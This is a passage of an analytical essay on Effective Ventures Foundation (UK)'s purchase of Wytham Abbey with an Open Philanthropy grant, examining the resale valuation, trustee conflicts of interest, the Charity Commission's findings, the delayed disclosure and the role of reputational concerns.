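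Open Philanthropy could have seen this in 2021. It could also have seen that it was most likely to ask for a sale when the project was struggling or money was short. Donors are often short of money when markets are falling, which is a bad time to sell an unusual house. The other two houses on the shortlist were also a reason to work out what would happen if Wytham sold for much less than £15 million. At the cheaper one's price per square foot, Wytham would have been worth about £8 million, although the comparison was imperfect because that house needed a lot of work.

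Zabel did not mention an independent valuation or a calculation of this kind, but she said that for a similar grant in future she would want to model the financial cost in more detail, including the resale, and settle plans and predictions for how people would use the venue. Her team could have done both in 2021, when it already had doubts about the value of the house and the plans for events. A more pessimistic resale price might not have stopped the grant, given how much money was available, but it would have made it much harder to treat a £17 million request as small.

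## Approval by the charity's board, conflicts of interest and disclosure

Open Philanthropy agreed to pay for Wytham, but another organisation had to own the house, employ the staff and be responsible for both. Cotton-Barratt asked the board of Effective Ventures to take this on. He and Zabel, the grant investigator, were both members of that board.

### The board's two decisions

According to Cotton-Barratt, the board first agreed to act as the project's fiscal sponsor and then decided to buy the house with the grant. He thought only the first decision was a real choice, because once the charity had accepted money earmarked for the house, it had an obligation to the donor. He said it would have been "wild" to decide anything else. He also thought the trustees had fewer options than critics assumed. They could not have spent the grant on another cause, and if they had refused it, the project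 would probably have found another legal home.

He is right that refusing the grant would not have given the charity £17 million for mosquito nets, but he understates what the trustees took on when they agreed to be the sponsor. They made the charity the owner of a Grade I listed house and attached its name to the purchase. Even if another organisation had been willing to do the same, that would not have made the purchase a good idea for this charity. As one forum commenter said, the board had to decide whether the purchase should happen under its stewardship.

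The purchase was also less automatic than he suggested. It was completed five months after Open Philanthropy's commitment, and Zabel's team had doubts about the condition of the house and the speed of the process. In England a buyer can normally withdraw without penalty until the two sides exchange contracts. If a survey had found serious problems, the trustees could and should have gone back to the donor, but it would have been strange to back out without a surprise of that kind.

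A commenter also objected that two of Cotton-Barratt's claims were hard to reconcile. Cotton-Barratt had said that the money was for this house only, and that the experiment was cheap because the charity kept the building. The commenter argued that if the charity could use the house only as a conference centre, it could not sell it to recover the money, and that if it was free to sell, it was choosing to keep a £15 million house instead of funding other work.

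The accounts largely support this objection. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* for the year to June 2022 classifies the house as a designated fund, meaning that the trustees had chosen to set it aside. After the purchase, it was therefore up to the trustees whether to keep the house, subject to their agreement with Open Philanthropy to review the venue later.

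Selling at once would still have made little sense. When someone suggested it in December 2022, another commenter replied that the charity had already paid the costs of buying and running the venue for a while was a fairly cheap way to find out whether to keep it.

### The six trustees

In the year of the purchase, the trustees were William MacAskill, Toby Ord, Claire Zabel, Owen Cotton-Barratt, Nick Beckstead and Tasha McCauley. Beckstead was chief executive of the FTX Foundation and MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to its Future Fund, but neither role gave them a stake in a grant from Open Philanthropy. If Cotton-Barratt and Zabel had recused themselves, four trustees would have remained to decide.

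Nobody has said publicly whether they did. No minutes, vote or record of recusals is public, and neither of them addressed this in their long replies to Willems. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) did keep minutes of its board meetings, which its auditor, Crowe, read as part of its checks. The charity also reported that when a trustee opposed a resolution, the board usually deferred it for further discussion. The approval therefore suggests that no trustee kept opposing the project, but it is weak evidence that anyone examined it closely.

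The charity's accounts include a note on related-party transactions, which are dealings with people or organisations close to those in charge. The charity listed £35 in royalties from a book by MacAskill and the donations from the FTX Foundation, which was run by one of the charity's trustees. It did not list the Wytham grant. This omission may have been correct, because accounting rules define a related party mainly by control or senior management, and Zabel did not run Open Philanthropy. But the accounts did not disclose that a trustee had investigated a £17 million grant to the charity.

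### Zabel's two roles

Zabel mentioned her seat on the board at the start of her reply to Willems. A reader then asked whether she had been the key decision-maker on a grant to a charity she had directed since July 2019, and she confirmed it. She said that large funders commonly had people on the boards of organisations they supported. She had joined partly because Open Philanthropy expected the two roles to complement each other, including when she investigated grants to the charity. Leaders at both organisations knew about the arrangement, and she was an unpaid trustee.

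One critic, who had worked in charities for 12 years and submitted at least 200 funding bids, was astounded, having never come across a funder that took a seat on a charity's board. The critic argued that even if some funders did, someone else at Open Philanthropy could have assessed the application. Defenders compared Zabel to an investor who joins a start-up's board to watch over the money. The critic replied that people always gave this example from business and never named a charity.

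Another commenter offered a more careful defence, accepting that there was a conflict of interest but calling it fairly mild. The commenter argued that Zabel gained nothing personally from the grant and sat on the board more or less as the funder's representative, and that Open Philanthropy and its donors were entitled to decide that her inside knowledge was worth having. A colleague assessing the grant without her would have lacked that knowledge, and some of the conflict would have remained if she had advised them. Even so, the commenter thought Open Philanthropy should have disclosed her dual role from the start, and that the donor personally needed to know about it for a grant this large.

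The critic answered that an organisation can accept a conflict of interest and still be wrong to do so. For example, if the critic's own charity had paid the critic's wife $300,000 for services after following every procedure, an auditor would hardly be satisfied to hear that the charity had looked into it and decided it was fine.

The defence works fairly well for Open Philanthropy. The money came from private donors, other people had to approve the recommendation, and Zabel had no financial motive. But a fellow trustee was asking for the money, and most people find it harder to refuse a colleague than a stranger. Her team was also already inclined to approve requests like this one. A second assessment by someone outside the charity would have cost little compared with the £17 million involved, and Zabel could still have told that person what she knew.

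Forum commenters paid less attention to the conflict at the charity, which was more serious. As a trustee, Zabel owed the charity her independent judgement about whether it should own the house, and after recommending the grant she was badly placed to argue against accepting it. Cotton-Barratt was not neutral about his own project either. Open Philanthropy could waive its own claim to impartial advice, but not the charity's. The usual remedy is for conflicted trustees to explain the proposal, leave the room and let the others decide. The board may have done this, but outsiders cannot tell without the minutes.

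### The regulator's findings

The Charity Commission later examined how the charity managed conflicts of interest, but its inquiry concerned FTX. It opened the inquiry on 19 December 2022, thirteen days after Willems's question and a month after the charity had reported the FTX bankruptcy to it as a serious incident. The inquiry report of May 2024 does not mention Wytham Abbey, so it contains no finding for or against the purchase.

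Its findings about the charity's controls are still relevant, because they cover the period when the board approved the house:

- The charity's governing document explained how to manage conflicts of interest, but trustees and staff had no formal training or guidance on what counted as a conflict or how to raise one.
- Trustees had to disclose potential conflicts on joining the board only from October 2022, six months after the purchase.
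- The charity had financial policies but did not keep to them or review them regularly as its income grew.
- It had a dedicated finance team only from 2022.

Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) had outgrown its administration by the time it bought the £15 million house, and other appointments also came after the purchase. The charity reported appointing a legal counsel in July 2022 and a chief executive that November.

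The Charity Commission found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts over the FTX Foundation's money, and it credited the trustees with correcting the weaknesses promptly. However, it found that two trustees' connections with FTX had made it unclear when they were acting for the charity and when for the FTX Foundation. The same doubt arises about Zabel and Open Philanthropy. A disclosure rule would probably have changed little, because the leaders of both organisations already knew about her two roles. Guidance on what a trustee should do after disclosing such roles would have been more useful.

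### How the purchase became public

Neither the charity nor Open Philanthropy announced the purchase. The facts came out in pieces, mostly in answer to other people.

| Date | Who | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | The New Yorker | The purchase and the name of the buyer |
| By early December 2022 | Shakeel Hashim, the charity's spokesman | The month of purchase, the purpose, and that a dedicated grant with no FTX money had paid for it |
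| December 2022 | Cotton-Barratt | The approximate price, the other houses and the board's part |
| December 2022 | Zabel | The main funder, her two roles and her team's doubts |
| After December 2022 | Open Philanthropy | A grant page with the amount |
| From August 2023 | The charity, in its accounts | The exact price |

The sentence in the New Yorker profile drew little attention. Willems had read the profile and passed over that sentence. In December, a tweet by Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of the movement, shocked and angered Willems, who posted the forum question a day later. Willems later regretted posting so quickly and not contacting the charity first.

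Cotton-Barratt said he had not announced the purchase because he disliked hype and had thought the natural time for a public post was when the project could take applications to run events. Zabel said that Open Philanthropy usually aimed to publish a grant within three months of its first payment, but was working through a backlog.

These reasons are weak for a purchase of this size. A short notice naming the buyer, the price and the funder would not have been hype. The project was also hosting trial groups at the house within three months, long before the public could read about it. The backlog may explain why many grant pages were late, but Open Philanthropy could have published this one sooner.

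Some commenters wanted the charity to announce large purchases before making them. One said outsiders had noticed this purchase largely by chance, and that members of the movement could not criticise decisions they had never heard of. This commenter wanted the charity to post every project above a certain cost on the forum, and guessed there would be two to ten a year. Another proposed quarterly reports on spending and results, but these would have covered Wytham only after the charity had bought it.

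Opponents of advance notice said it would take up staff time, and that in some places a buyer who waits an extra week loses any reasonably priced property. They also doubted that it would have helped, since some forum members would have liked the plan, others would have hated it, and the buyers would still have had to decide. One person who had never worked for the charity recalled discussing the idea with a couple of people months beforehand, without knowing the price. This was little comfort to a sceptic, since people whom the organisers consult informally are likely to be sympathetic.

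Announcing the purchase in April 2022 would have avoided most of these difficulties. Publicity during the negotiations might have raised the price or made the charity lose the house, but that risk ended once the sale was complete. Before then, the trustees could have shown the plan in confidence to a few people likely to dislike it.

An announcement in April would also have named the funder seven months before FTX failed, when few people had reason to suspect that FTX had paid. One defender of the purchase thought that a fanfare then would have brought even worse publicity. An announcement would certainly have brought some bad publicity, but the charity could have explained its decision at a time of its choosing, instead of answering accusations in December during a scandal about another donor.

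### How much reputation counted

Cotton-Barratt said in 2022 that he had been a little nervous about how the purchase would look. But he thought it better to be guided by what was good than by what looked good, and he was happy to defend the choice.

Many readers replied that appearances have consequences, so anyone trying to do good has to count them. One reader imagined that bad press made a single billionaire 0.1% less likely to get involved. If that person would have given £1 billion, the expected loss is £1 million. On the rough figures used earlier for hire, running costs and capital, a venue in use every day would have saved about £450,000 a year, so the loss would cancel more than two years of savings. But anyone can invent such numbers. A defender pointed out that a movement that ignored its press might attract some billionaires, and that wanting to be popular tends to distort people's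 estimates.

The reader who had asked why the house was worth £15 million made a better argument. Bad publicity often starts from a reasonable worry that people who control a lot of money will get carried away and rationalise what they spend. Someone who sees a charity buy a manor house for its movement's meetings, and finds no published costing, has some reason to trust the charity less. The purchase looked bad partly because it had real faults, including the overlapping roles and the missing figures.

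In 2024 Cotton-Barratt qualified his view, saying he had never meant that publicity should have no influence on decisions, only that it should not drive them. He would change course to protect reputation on fairly unimportant matters, but would resist doing so on whatever was central to a project. He had once found it distasteful to work out how other people might see him or his organisations, and he now considered that a mistake. By this later rule, reputation could have counted against Wytham in 2021, because a good venue near Oxford was central to his project but a fifteenth-century manor house was not. However, finding a plainer building would probably have taken longer.

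Zabel called it a mistake on her part that her team had given little thought to how the grant would affect everyone else's reputation. The team had discussed the effect on Open Philanthropy's own reputation, including with the communications staff. It had thought of the house mainly as a resource for people working on existential risk, and had not thought enough about how sponsorship by a charity then called the Centre for Effective Altruism would make it sound like a project of the whole movement. The sponsorship, which Cotton-Barratt had presented as a limited decision, therefore caused much of the reputational damage. Zabel still thought a funder should rarely reject an otherwise solid grant because of how it looks, since that habit is hard to contain and can prevent a lot of good work.

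The trustees were best placed to consider how the purchase would affect the charity's reputation. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) listed a major loss of reputation among its key risks, but did not appoint a head of communications until the third quarter of 2022. There is no public record of whether the trustees discussed this risk when they approved the purchase of Wytham Abbey, or of what they said about it.

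Two days after the charity announced that it would sell the abbey, Berger (2024) wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that he had been wrong not to object to the grant. As co-chief executive, he had judged that it posed no major risk to Open Philanthropy as an institution and concluded that it was not his place to stop it. He had not foreseen that something people could mock as an "effective altruist castle" would become a symbol of hypocrisy and harm many people and organisations that had no part in the decision.

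Berger did not regret that the grant fell below the later funding bar. He thought a funder with no such grants had spent too cautiously when money was plentiful. He also wanted Open Philanthropy to keep making large bets that could fail, even embarrassingly. But he would now set a higher standard for any grant that might look extravagant and hurt the wider communities around it. He and Zabel's team had both made the error of asking mainly how the house would affect Open Philanthropy.
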